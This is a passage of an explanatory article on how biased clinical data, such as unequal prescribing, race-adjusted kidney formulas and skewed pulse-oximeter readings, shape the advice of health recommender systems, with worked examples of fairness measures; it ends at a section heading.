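# Bias in health recommender systems: how biased training data shapes personalised medical advice

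## What is a health recommender system, and when is one biased?

A health recommender system is software that suggests health-related items or actions for a particular person, such as medications, diagnoses, tests, recipes, exercise plans, doctors or articles. Some systems advise clinicians, some advise patients through an app or website, and some do both. Most base their suggestions on training data, which are the records, texts or user behaviour they learn from. These data reflect the gaps and unequal treatment in the medical care that produced them. A system that copies these patterns can give some people worse advice for reasons unrelated to their health.

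The field is young and still mostly academic. *Why health recommender systems struggle to reach clinical practice* (El Miayar and Berrado, 2026) reviewed 136 systems described in journals between 2014 and 2025 and found that only five had reached routine use. Treatment was the most common subject, with 62 systems, followed by information and navigation (40), diagnosis and risk prediction (38), and prevention and lifestyle (38). Many systems covered more than one of these subjects.

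### The main kinds of system

Ana is a hypothetical 58-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. In one week, her doctor's prescribing software suggests an additional drug, a diet app sends her a meal plan, and her insurer's website shows her a list of diabetes specialists. Different methods usually produce these three kinds of advice, and the method matters for bias because it determines what the software learns from.

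Collaborative filtering would suit the list of doctors. It compares users' behaviour and suggests to each user what similar users chose, as online shops do. The software learns from bookings, ratings and clicks and needs no medical knowledge. It would rank highest the doctors whom patients resembling Ana had booked or rated highly. HealthNet, a social network for patients, took much the same approach, matching people with similar conditions and suggesting doctors whom the matched patients had consulted. Figueroa, Torkamaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Health Recommender Systems to Promote Health Equity* that its developers did not report the patients' demographic background, so an outsider cannot tell whose experience the suggestions reflected. The method is rare in health. De Croon (2021), in *Health Recommender Systems*, reviewed 73 systems for laypeople and found only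 three that relied on it alone.

Content-based filtering describes each article, video or recipe by its features and recommends a ranked list of items similar to those the user already liked. If Ana reads two articles on low-salt cooking, it recommends a third. De Croon considers the method especially useful for large libraries of a single kind of material, such as MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's consumer health information.

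Her meal plan more likely comes from a knowledge-based system, which applies explicit rules and medical facts to her diagnosis, weight, allergies and food preferences. The rules come from guidelines or experts, so such a system may learn nothing from earlier patients. The rules can be simple. One system for older people at home did not suggest outdoor activities after dark. Other systems do more calculation, such as an assistant for people with diabetes that takes account of carbohydrate intake and of past and planned exercise. The output may be a list, a plan or a single instruction. De Croon counted 49 of the 73 systems as using this kind of knowledge, including 32 hybrids, which combine methods.

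To choose the extra drug, Ana's doctor may be using a model that predicts a set of medications. Developers train these models on electronic health records, the digital files where hospitals and clinics keep a patient's diagnoses, tests, notes and treatments. Much of the research uses MIMIC, a family of public datasets of patient records from one Boston hospital. Training uses the diagnoses and procedures from each past visit as the input and the drugs that clinicians prescribed as the right answer. Given Ana's record, the model estimates a probability for every drug in its catalogue and recommends the most likely ones as a set, because she takes several drugs at once and some combinations are dangerous. The model learns what clinicians tend to prescribe, but the training data often do not show whether those drugs helped the patients.

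Ana could also skip this software and ask a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Its makers did not build it as a health recommender, but in one conversation it will discuss drugs, write a meal plan and explain what kind of specialist she should see. Ana writes to it in ordinary prose, so whatever she mentions about herself is mixed in with her symptoms, and it replies in prose too. The reviews of health recommenders barely cover this kind of advice. El Miayar and Berrado counted one conversational system among their 136, and they acknowledge that a search built around the term "recommender system" can miss tools that do the same work under another name.

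### When a difference is a bias

Researchers use "bias" in both a statistical and a moral sense. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) separates the two, using "bias" mostly for statistical matters, such as the gap between what a model learned and the real world, and "fairness" for how a system ought to behave. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) combines them, defining bias as systematic partiality that disadvantages certain groups or individuals.

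A health recommender system is biased when its advice or its accuracy differs systematically between groups of patients in a way that medical need does not justify. For example, a system is biased if it offers women a weaker treatment than men with the same disease, or if it offers both sexes the same treatments but picks the wrong one more often for women. A single wrong suggestion is not enough to make a system biased.

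The clause about need is hard to apply because many differences in advice are medically appropriate. Suppose Ana has a brother of the same age, height and weight who uses the same diet app. The Mifflin–St Jeor equation, which dietitians use to estimate the energy a body burns at rest, gives him 166 kilocalories a day more than her, so identical meal plans would be wrong for at least one of them. Medical needs also differ by age. Schlör (2022), in *Towards Responsible Medical Diagnostics Recommendation Systems*, describes a planned recommender that would help hospital staff choose among about 2,000 possible examinations, and observes that children and elderly patients need different ones. Comparing the examinations the software suggests for each age group would therefore be a poor test of its fairness.

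A system can be biased because it treats everyone the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, a score that influences who receives a liver transplant. The score relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood that doctors use to judge how well the kidneys work. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but the score applies the same reference standard to both, so it underestimates kidney problems in women and lowers their chance of a transplant.

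Adaptation is harder to distinguish from bias when it responds to people's money or surroundings rather than their medical needs. Figueroa and colleagues want recommenders to adapt to a user's budget, and to suggest indoor exercise where the streets are unsafe. *Algorithmic fairness in AI-based fitness advice* similarly criticises uniform advice because a plan that assumes paid facilities, reliable transport or plenty of free time can be relevant and still exclude people. It seems reasonable to call a cheaper plan an adaptation if it works equally well and a bias if it works less well, but this requires finding out how well each plan works.

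### Three measures of bias

The simplest kind of recommender either suggests a certain drug or does not. R = 1 means it suggests the drug, Y = 1 means the patient needs it, and G is the patient's group, a or b. Researchers have three common ways to measure bias in such a recommender.

**Equal recommendation rates.** The software suggests the drug to the same share of each group:

P(R = 1 | G = a) = P(R = 1 | G = b)

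The technical literature calls this demographic parity or statistical parity.

**Equal error rates among patients with the same need.** Among those who need the drug, the same share of each group gets the suggestion, and among those who do not need it, the same share gets it wrongly:

P(R = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(R = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Hardt, Price and Srebro named this condition equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They called the weaker version, which covers only patients with y = 1, equal opportunity.

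**Unchanged advice in a counterfactual audit.** Such an audit changes only a patient's stated identity and checks whether the advice changes. If f is the recommender and x is everything else about the patient, the condition is:

f(x, a) = f(x, b)

Auditors usually report the share of test cases in which the two sides differ.

Suppose a clinic sees 100 men and 100 women with joint pain. Gout is more common in men, so suppose 40 of the men and 20 of the women have it and need a gout drug.

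| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who need the drug | 40 | 20 |
| Correct suggestions | 36 of 40 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Needless suggestions | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All suggestions | 42 (42%) | 26 (26%) |

The software passes the equal-error test because it makes errors at the same rate for both sexes, but its recommendation rates for the two sexes differ by 16 percentage points, so it fails the test of equal recommendation rates.

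A more accurate system could not pass both tests either, since even a flawless one would suggest the drug to 40 men and 20 women. Let p be the share of a group that needs the drug, T the share of those patients who get the suggestion, and F the share of the other patients who get it anyway. The group's recommendation rate is then T × p + F × (1 − p), or F + (T − F) × p. If T and F are the same for men and women, the gap between their recommendation rates is (T − F) multiplied by the difference in p. In the clinic that is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 points. The gap disappears only if need is equally common in both groups or if T equals F, in which case the software is useless because it suggests the drug as often to people without gout as to people with it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) both state this result in general form.

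Equalising the recommendation rates harms some patients. To bring the women up to 42 suggestions while still reaching 18 of the 20 who need the drug, the software has to offer it to 24 women without gout, compared with six men without gout. To bring the men down to 26, it has to leave at least 14 men with gout untreated. The first option still satisfies equal opportunity, because that weaker condition ignores patients who do not need the drug. *Machine learning fairness notions* points out more generally that equal opportunity and equal recommendation rates can both hold where the full equal-error condition cannot.

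Hardt and colleagues reject equal recommendation rates as a test for bias, for reasons that apply well to medicine. Requiring equal rates can rule out a perfectly accurate system. It also allows careless selection in one group as long as the rates match, which they warn can happen naturally when there is little training data for that group. Equal rates therefore seem a poor choice as the only test of a medical recommender.

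Equal error rates can hide bias because they depend on records of who needed the drug, and those records can be wrong. Software developers rarely know who needed it. They know what a clinician diagnosed or prescribed, and Schlör warns that past examinations do not necessarily reflect the best choice for the patient. Suppose the clinic's doctors had overlooked gout in another 20 women, so that 40 women and 40 men needed the drug. The table above would not change, because it would count those 20 women as not needing it. If the eight "needless" suggestions were spread evenly over the 80 women whose records show no gout, two would reach the overlooked patients. The software would then serve 20 of the 40 women who need the drug and 36 of the 40 men, yet its recorded error rates would still be equal. The 16-point gap in recommendation rates would be the only visible sign of a problem, so such a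 gap is worth investigating even though it does not prove bias on its own.

The counterfactual audit is appealing largely because it doesn't require knowing what patients truly need. An auditor submits the same patient description twice, once with "man" and once with "woman", and compares the answers. This suits LLMs, whose inner workings outsiders usually cannot inspect, and *Algorithmic fairness in AI-based fitness advice* reports that research on them has moved towards task-specific audits of this type. Because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, a careful auditor also repeats each version unchanged to see how much the answers vary by chance.

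The liver score best shows what the audit can miss. Its formula uses one creatinine standard for both sexes, so changing the patient's sex while keeping the same blood test doesn't change the score. The score passes the audit even though women are still worse off. Hardt and colleagues describe a related problem with software that omits race or sex from its inputs. Other features often reveal the omitted attribute, and changing the stated race or sex doesn't change those features.

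A changed answer may also be correct. If a swollen toe is the only evidence, a doctor could reasonably think gout more likely in a man than in a woman. Once a laboratory has found urate crystals in the joint fluid, the diagnosis is settled, and giving a woman a different drug would need some other medical reason, such as pregnancy. Good audit cases are those in which the diagnosis is already settled.

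Recommenders that return lists or sets of items need a small extension of the equal-error idea. Say Ana takes five drugs, and a model proposes four, three of which are on her list. Its precision, the share of proposals that are right, is 75%, and its recall, the share of her drugs that it found, is 60%. Researchers average these scores within each group of patients and compare the averages to find the accuracy gap, which is the difference in how often recommendations are right for one group and for another. Wang and colleagues cite similar gaps outside medicine, in film and music recommenders that served women and older users worse.

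Which measure matters most is partly a question of values, and people disagree about it. In *Understanding Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Kecki and Said (2024) described four measures in plain language to 131 people, three quarters of them in Sweden, and asked which was fairest between high-income and low-income patients. When the software chose patients for intensive care, the most popular answer was equal error rates, with 34%. When it suggested a blood test for vitamin deficiency, 35% preferred equal overall accuracy. A notable share said they did not understand the options. Priorities also vary by medical field. According to Liu and colleagues, radiologists look for equal performance across groups, while equal decision rates carry more weight in liver transplantation.

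### What researchers test recommenders for

Developers mostly test whether the software reproduces stored data. Of the 136 systems that El Miayar and Berrado reviewed, 99 had only an offline evaluation, in which developers ran the software on existing data and no patient or clinician acted on the advice. Ninety-six studies measured only technical results, such as accuracy or ranking quality, and four concentrated on clinical outcomes. The review has no separate count of bias tests. Its nearest category is ethical safeguards that developers explicitly built into the system, which covers transparency and accountability as well as fairness and includes 12 systems (8.8%). Probably fewer than 12 compared groups of patients.

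Reviews with a different scope report similar findings. Of the 73 systems for laypeople in De Croon's review, 34 were evaluated offline, without users. Precision was the most common measure in those evaluations, used in 18 studies, followed by accuracy in 13. Six systems were tested in a randomised trial. Most studies scored very badly on De Croon's "ethics and bias" rating, which measures how well researchers reported ethical issues and possible biases in their own study, not bias in the advice. *The evaluation of health recommender systems* (2024) covers 36 papers with human participants and lists accuracy, engagement, clinical or behavioural results and participants' opinions as outcomes. In *Development of an Evaluation Index System for Health Recommender Systems*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2025) found no validated common framework for judging these systems.

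A model's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups of patients. If a model is right for 80% of a majority that makes up nine tenths of the test patients, and for 50% of the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy is 77%. Readers of a paper that reports only this number cannot see the 30-point gap.

The test users also do not always resemble the intended users. Forberger (2026) found this mismatch in a review of digital nudges and recommenders for preventing obesity. Figueroa and colleagues report that developers have hardly tested health recommenders among people on low incomes or from racial and ethnic minorities, and that most studies come from the United States and China.

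There is much research on bias in medical AI, but it has developed largely separately from work on health recommenders. Liu and colleagues found 467 studies of fairness in clinical AI, all using retrospective data. Of these, 261 considered race or ethnicity, 241 sex or gender, and 141 age. Most of the studies (435) compared groups. Of those, 346 used equal-performance measures and 134 compared recommendation or decision rates. Only 20 of the 467 used a measure of fairness between individuals, the category that includes counterfactual tests.

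The same software can look fair by one of these measures and unfair by another, so results from different studies are hard to compare. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) does not pool results from its field because the tasks, datasets, prompts and metrics differ too much. A system with a ten-point gap in one study is not necessarily more biased than a system with a five-point gap in another.

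## How do medical research and patient records come to be biased?

Accuracy gaps and equal-error tests both rely on stored data being correct. Those data come from clinical research and patient records, and their flaws affect some groups more than others. Some people never took part in the research or have almost nothing on record. Others have long records that document worse treatment or contain wrong readings or test scores that a formula adjusted for their race.

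### Who takes part in research

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of the earliest drug trials. It reversed the policy in 1993, and that year Congress required research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and racial minorities. Women's representation in trials has since improved, but Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2026), in *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, describe women as still substantially underrepresented in trials of heart drugs and heart procedures. They link this to drugs that work less well in women and cause them more side effects.

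A trial's overall result can hide differences between groups, just as a model's overall accuracy can. Suppose a drug prevents 20% of heart attacks in men and 4% in women, and three quarters of the participants are men. If both sexes had the same starting risk, the trial would show that the drug prevents 16% of heart attacks, and a guideline might then recommend it to everyone. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab may be a real example. According to *Sex and gender-related differences in neurological diseases*, it appears to help men more, and one study suggested a limited effect in women. Researchers can detect such a difference only if they enrol enough people of both sexes and analyse their results separately.

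The same gaps affect advice on exercise and pain. Mathur (2026) reports in *Why exercise science still treats the male body as the default* that exercise research still relies heavily on male participants. Women have chronic back and neck pain more often than men, yet a review found that UK guidelines on these conditions ignore pregnancy, menopause and hormonal changes (Pulse, *Women ‘overlooked’ in back and neck treatment guidelines, researchers warn*). A knowledge-based recommender that takes its rules from such guidelines leaves out the same factors.

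Genetic research is even more lopsided. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in people with a disease. As of mid-2025, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of participants in these studies, according to *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*. The share of studies conducted mainly on Europeans has fallen by only 5% since the first count in 2009.

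Polygenic scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate one person's risk. These variants are often only markers that tend to sit near the ones that cause disease, and that pairing differs between populations, so a score built on data from Europeans predicts less well for others. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, the European samples for whether a person ever starts smoking were about 22 times as large as the African ones. Diet advice has a similar weakness. In *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicted people's blood-sugar responses to meals with a correlation of 0.77 in a group of 1,002. They warn that the shortage of non-European participants in their field limits how well such models work for other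 populations.

Genetic studies of heart disease and stroke have become more diverse, which is somewhat encouraging. The median number of ancestry groups per study nearly tripled in four years, and more than half the participants in recent studies came from datasets linked to electronic health records, as *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* shows. But recruiting through health records leaves out people who don't have them.

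### Who has a full record

People who rarely see a doctor have few test results and diagnoses on file. In all but eight US states, Black and Hispanic children were less likely than white children to get the recommended preventive medical and dental visits, according to a Commonwealth Fund report summarised in Healthcare Innovation's *Addressing Racial and Ethnic Health Disparities* (2026). Adults face similar gaps, and The Nation's Health reports that people of colour are less likely to have a regular source of primary care.

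Sparse patient records are misleading because a missing diagnosis looks like good health, as in the gout example. If Ana had no regular doctor, her diabetes might first appear in her records on the day an emergency department admitted her.

MIMIC covers a narrower group of patients than most hospital data. Its records come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and MIMIC-III, an edition that many researchers use, covers patients who stayed in the hospital's intensive care units between 2001 and 2012. It leaves out people with Ana's conditions who manage them well at home. It also ends before 2013, when US regulators approved the first SGLT2 inhibitor, one of a newer class of diabetes drugs, so a model trained only on MIMIC-III cannot have learned to suggest one.

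Many patient records also lack the details an auditor needs to check for bias. Veenhuizen and O'Malley examined 38 studies of past patient records. Seventeen left out ethnicity, none recorded gender separately from the sex in the patient's paperwork, and none included intersex patients. Nobody can calculate an accuracy gap for a group that is not identified in the data. The Commonwealth Fund report warns that US federal support for collecting race and ethnicity data is declining, which would make the problem worse.

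### What doctors did

Even a complete medical record shows the treatment a patient received, which may not be the treatment they needed. A review by Veenhuizen and O'Malley covers 41 papers from 2018 to 2023 on the care of real patients. Of the 38 studies based on past records, 33 found a significant difference between the treatment of men and women. Of the 29 that adjusted for factors such as age or other illnesses, 25 still found one.

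Most of these studies report odds ratios. The odds of getting a treatment are the share of patients who get it divided by the share who don't, and the ratio compares women's odds with men's. If half the men get a treatment and the odds ratio is 0.60, about 38% of the women get it. The review includes these adjusted results:

| Treatment | Women's odds relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Procedure to reopen a narrowed heart artery | 0.60 |
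| Clozapine for schizophrenia that resists other drugs | 0.66 |
| Statins for patients with diseased arteries | 0.68 |
| Liver transplant | 0.78 |
| Opioid pain relief from ambulance crews | 0.90 |
| Drugs for dementia | 1.71 |

Some women face a larger gap than others. In one of the liver studies, the odds ratio for a transplant was 0.82 for white women and 0.42 for Black women.

The count of 33 out of 38 probably overstates how common such differences are, because the reviewers searched for terms such as "sexism" and "gender bias", which papers that found no difference are less likely to use. The results were also mixed. Women were more likely to get dementia drugs, and a study of 19 routine checks in diabetes care found no significant difference on any of them.

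A difference in treatment doesn't always mean that someone got worse care. Women with Parkinson's disease had about half the odds men had of being referred for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses an implanted device. Once referred, women and men were about equally likely to have the operation, and among those who did not, women were more likely than men to have declined it. In Scotland, men were more likely than women to receive proven heart attack treatment but fared worse afterwards, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Women in Scotland do not receive equal treatment to men*. Veenhuizen and O'Malley acknowledge that their evidence often does not show whether either sex was at a disadvantage, and a developer who trains software on the same records has no better way to tell.

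The clearest example of racial bias is the kind of prescription Ana's doctor is considering. The Nation's Health reports that white patients have the lowest rate of diabetes in the United States but are more likely to receive the newer, more expensive drugs and devices. Black people with diabetes are hospitalised at more than twice the rate of white patients. Some of these prescriptions reflect money or access rather than medical need, and software that learns from them can't distinguish those from the rest.

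Pain is especially open to unequal treatment because no laboratory test measures it, so clinicians have to decide how far to believe the patient. *Trends in Opioid Prescribing by Race/Ethnicity* (Pletcher et al., 2008) analysed visits for pain to US emergency departments between 1993 and 2005. White patients got an opioid at 31% of visits, Hispanic patients at 24% and Black patients at 23%. It is hard to see a medical reason for the gap, though the rate for white patients is not necessarily the right one, given how many Americans became addicted to opioids in those years.

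False beliefs about race may explain part of the bias. In *Racial Bias in Pain Assessment and Treatment Recommendations*, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked 222 white medical students and junior doctors whether they believed, for example, that Black people have thicker skin than white people. About half endorsed at least one false statement. These participants rated a Black patient's pain as lower than a white patient's and chose less suitable treatment for the Black patient. Researchers now test LLMs for the same pattern.

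### What the instruments measured

Measuring devices can introduce errors into patient records even when the clinician has no prejudice. A pulse oximeter, for example, clips onto a finger, shines light through it, and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much light comes through. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the device tends to read too high in people with darker skin.

Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of blood taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that normally reassures staff, the blood test showed a dangerously low oxygen level, under 88%, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* also describes missed low oxygen as three times as common in Black patients and points out that the error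 affects every AI model that takes oxygen readings as an input.

Enrolling more Black patients would not solve this, because their readings would contain the same error. Stricter rules for staff would not solve it either. A hospital that gives extra oxygen to every patient with a reading under 92% will still miss more of the Black patients who need it. *Interventions to improve racial and ethnic equity in critical care* argues more generally that, under standardised care, a biased instrument can endanger minority patients even when the clinicians are unbiased.

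Human judgement can also bias the data. Developers often train skin-disease software on photographs labelled by dermatologists, who are less accurate on darker skin.

### How clinicians described patients

Clinical notes matter more as LLMs start to read whole patient files. In *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022), Michael Sun and colleagues searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients for words such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused". After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of white patients of having at least one such word in their notes. Some of these words may be accurate, but a later reader can't tell from "noncompliant" whether a patient ignored the advice or couldn't afford the drug.

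The size of the racial gap in stigmatizing language depends on the word list and the hospital. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) searched 48,651 admission notes for a different set of terms and found them in 2.5% of notes, with a difference of less than one percentage point between Black and white patients.

Wording that casts doubt on a patient can change treatment. Goddu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Words Matter?*, gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about the same invented patient, a man in pain from sickle cell disease. One note was neutral and the other cast doubt on him. Those who read the second note thought less of the patient and chose weaker pain treatment. One clinician's opinion can therefore affect what the next one prescribes, and both the opinion and the prescription then go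 into the training data.

### Race in clinical formulas

Some bias got into the data through a formula that doctors adopted deliberately. Laboratories use a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a higher number means healthier kidneys. In 1999 researchers added an adjustment for Black patients. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday in March 2026, the researchers relied on studies with few Black participants and on a false theory about creatinine levels.

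For a man whose creatinine (Cr) is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 version of the formula was:

eGFR = 141 × (Cr / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

The version that replaced it in 2021 is:

eGFR = 142 × (Cr / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the old formula for estimating kidney function gives a score of 18.6 if he is white and 21.5 if he is Black. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their score falls to 20, so only the white man qualifies. The Black man has to wait until his kidney function falls to a level that the formula would score as 17.3 in a white man. The new formula gives both men 19.7, so both qualify.

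The inflated scores did damage beyond transplants, also affecting drug doses, referrals to specialists and entry to clinical trials, according to *Interventions to improve racial and ethnic equity in critical care*.

Kidney specialists argued for years about removing race from the formula that estimates kidney function. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that some saw the change as an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought it unscientific to sort patients into Black and non-Black. A task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended the new formula in 2021, and the US transplant system required a race-free score from July 2022.

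The transplant system then tried to undo past harm by requiring hospitals, from January 2023, to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified sooner and credit them with the lost time. More than 21,000 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney by June 2025. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have contributed to the rise.

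Fewer than one in three Black kidney transplant candidates received any credit, partly because their medical records were sparse. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, suggested that some were not diagnosed until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. Others may have had results scattered across several health systems, which their transplant centre lacked the staff to trace.

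Drug decisions have been slower to change. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging clinicians nationwide to use race-free scores when choosing medicines. That October, McGovern (2026) reported in *From Equation to Equity* that US health systems had adopted the 2021 formula unevenly. Records from the past few years therefore probably mix old and new scores, so the same score can reflect different kidney function in two patients.

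### Which other formulas have changed, and the case for keeping race

*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties are moving away from race-based tools. Vyas and Levy's *From Recommendation to Reality* (2026) counts at least eight formulas that have dropped race since 2020, but many others still use it. An earlier study cited by For The Record identified 48 calculators using race, only seven of which had been changed.

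The adjustments did not all work in the same direction:

- **Childbirth.** A calculator rated Black and Hispanic women 20% less likely than white women to give birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean, according to NYU Langone. This could steer them towards another operation. The revised version leaves out race.
- **Lungs.** The old formulas used a separate standard for each racial group, and the lower one for Black patients could make damaged lungs look normal. European and American specialist societies endorsed a single averaged standard in 2023.
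- **Heart disease.** The older calculator rated Black patients as being at higher risk than others with the same test results, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins, as KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* explains. The race-free replacement, called PREVENT, became the rule in March 2026, according to the doctor who wrote Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026).
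- **Donated kidneys.** An index rated kidneys from Black donors as poorer in quality until June 2024, when the transplant system removed race from it, as the National Kidney Foundation's *A Kidney Transplant Equity Milestone* (2024) reports.

The main argument for keeping race in risk formulas is accuracy. Suppose a third of patients belong to a group with a 14% risk of heart disease and the rest have an 8% risk, although their test results are the same. A formula that ignores the group puts everyone's risk at 10%. If doctors prescribe a preventive drug at 12%, the higher-risk group goes without it. AJMC describes a study in which adding race improved predictions, with the largest gains for Black people in heart disease, Asian people in breast cancer and Hispanic people in lung cancer. The models with race were also better at identifying high-risk patients when care was scarce.

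Supporters of removing race adjustments argue that race only stands in for other causes, such as poverty or poor care, and that doctors should measure those directly. DiMe, which publishes a toolkit for hospitals that want to drop the adjustments, argues that individual care should rest on the most relevant factors, not on broad racial categories. PREVENT, for example, can include a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. When doctors need a more precise estimate of kidney function, they can add a second blood test, cystatin C (Pharmacy Times, 2026).

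The case for keeping race in medical formulas seems weakest for kidneys, where a better test can replace it. It is stronger for forecasts of future disease, at least until someone measures the causes that race stands in for. The lung formulas are harder to judge. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) points out that lung results affect insurance and employment as well as medical care. A lower score can get a Black patient an earlier diagnosis, but it can also disqualify that patient from a job that requires healthy lungs.

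### Using AI to find biased medical information

Race adjustments took decades to remove, partly because people first had to notice them. Dori-Hacohen, Montenegro and colleagues (2021) proposed using AI to find such biases faster. They coined "bisinformation" for biased health information, as distinct from misinformation. The recommender systems behind search engines and social media strongly influence which health information people see, so the researchers wanted to build bias detection into those systems.

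Several of the same researchers later tried the idea on teaching materials. In *Reducing Biases towards Minoritized Populations in Medical Curricular Content via Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Salavati and colleagues had medical experts mark biased passages in more than 12,000 pages from medical courses, then trained software to flag similar passages for an expert to review. Their best general model ranked a biased passage above an unbiased one 92.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

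That tool checks what medical students read, but it does not filter search results or clean patient records. Using AI to catch bias in patient care also seems to be at an early stage. An April 2026 KFF brief, which AONL summarised in *Brief discusses promise, pitfalls of AI use in reducing health disparities* (2026), still lists spotting clinicians' bias as something AI could do.

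## How does a recommender turn biased data into biased advice?

Bias in training data can pass into a recommender's advice in five ways. The software may copy unequal decisions, predict a poor stand-in for medical need, have too few examples of some kinds of patients, infer a patient's race or sex from other details, or learn from the results of its own earlier advice. Several often happen at once.

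### Copying past decisions

Developers train a medication model by adjusting it to reduce the error between its estimated probabilities and the prescriptions on record. Among patients with similar records, that error is smallest when the estimate equals the share who were prescribed the drug.

Suppose 600 patients in group A and 600 in group B all need the same drug, but doctors gave it to 540 in group A and 360 in group B. If the data distinguish the groups, the model learns that the probability of receiving the drug is 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B. Otherwise, it learns a probability of 900 / 1,200, or 0.75, for everyone.

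The advice then depends on the cut-off, which is the probability a patient must reach before the software recommends the drug:

| | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can tell the groups apart | Recommends the drug to everyone | Recommends it to group A only |
| Model that cannot | Recommends it to everyone | Recommends it to everyone |

At a cut-off of 0.7, the doctors' 30-point gap becomes a 100-point gap, even though the model's probabilities match the records exactly. At 0.5, the gap disappears. A developer might choose the higher cut-off to avoid needless prescriptions, without thinking about either group.

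Recommending the drug to everyone is the right policy here, but an offline test may not show that, because it grades the advice against what doctors prescribed:

| Measure | Recommend to everyone | Recommend to group A only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in need who get the suggestion | 100% | 50% |
| Precision against the records | 75% | 90% |
| Recall against the records | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy against the records | 75% | 65% |
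| Accuracy if doctors had treated only 240 of group B | 65% | 75% |

The equal policy scores lower on precision because the test counts 300 correct suggestions as mistakes, 240 of them in group B. Precision was the most common measure in the offline evaluations that De Croon reviewed, so a developer who followed common practice could pick the version that leaves out group B. The equal policy scores higher on recall and accuracy in this case. It would lose its lead on accuracy if doctors had treated fewer than half of group B, so the test is least reliable where past treatment was worst.

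Training also favours any input that separates the groups, because predicting 0.9 for one group and 0.6 for the other fits the records better than predicting 0.75 for both.

### Predicting a stand-in for need

Developers often have no record of patients' medical need, so they train the system on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes the best-known example, a care-management algorithm that predicted patients' future costs and so made Black patients less likely to get extra care than equally needy white patients.

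A recorded diagnosis is also a proxy for disease, because a patient has to see a doctor and have a test to get one. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this with data in which everyone had a blood test for diabetes. A model that learned from doctors' diagnoses, using age, race and body mass index, underestimated the risk for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) puts the problem in a short formula:

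recorded illness = true illness × tested

A recommender can learn from records that count untested patients as healthy, even when they are ill. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 with a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other, regardless of who is ill. The records show 160 cases in the first group and 80 in the second, so a model trained on them learns risks of 16% and 8%, although the true risk is 20% in both. If the software suggests a test to anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it suggests one only to the group that doctors already test more. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) warns that acting on such predictions prolongs the undertesting, and gives lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients as an example of how undertesting starts.

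Training only on people who had the test would give the right answer of 20% for both groups here. In practice, doctors usually test people who seem ill, so a model trained on those people alone may be wrong about everyone else.

Like race and sex, a patient's other illnesses can affect how often they are tested. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that patients with diabetes in UK health records had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test for kidney disease in any six-month period. Ana would get regular kidney tests because of her diabetes, while a neighbour with the same early kidney disease but no diabetes might go undiagnosed for years. If doctors had tested people without diabetes as often as people with it, they would have made an estimated 155 diagnoses for every 100 that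 a standard model predicted.

The researchers' correction brought that down to 101 for every 100. It treats the true stage of disease as unknown and estimates it from when patients were tested and how advanced their disease was by then. It assumes that the tests are always accurate and that the disease never improves. Nobody tested everyone in those records to check the result.

### Too few examples

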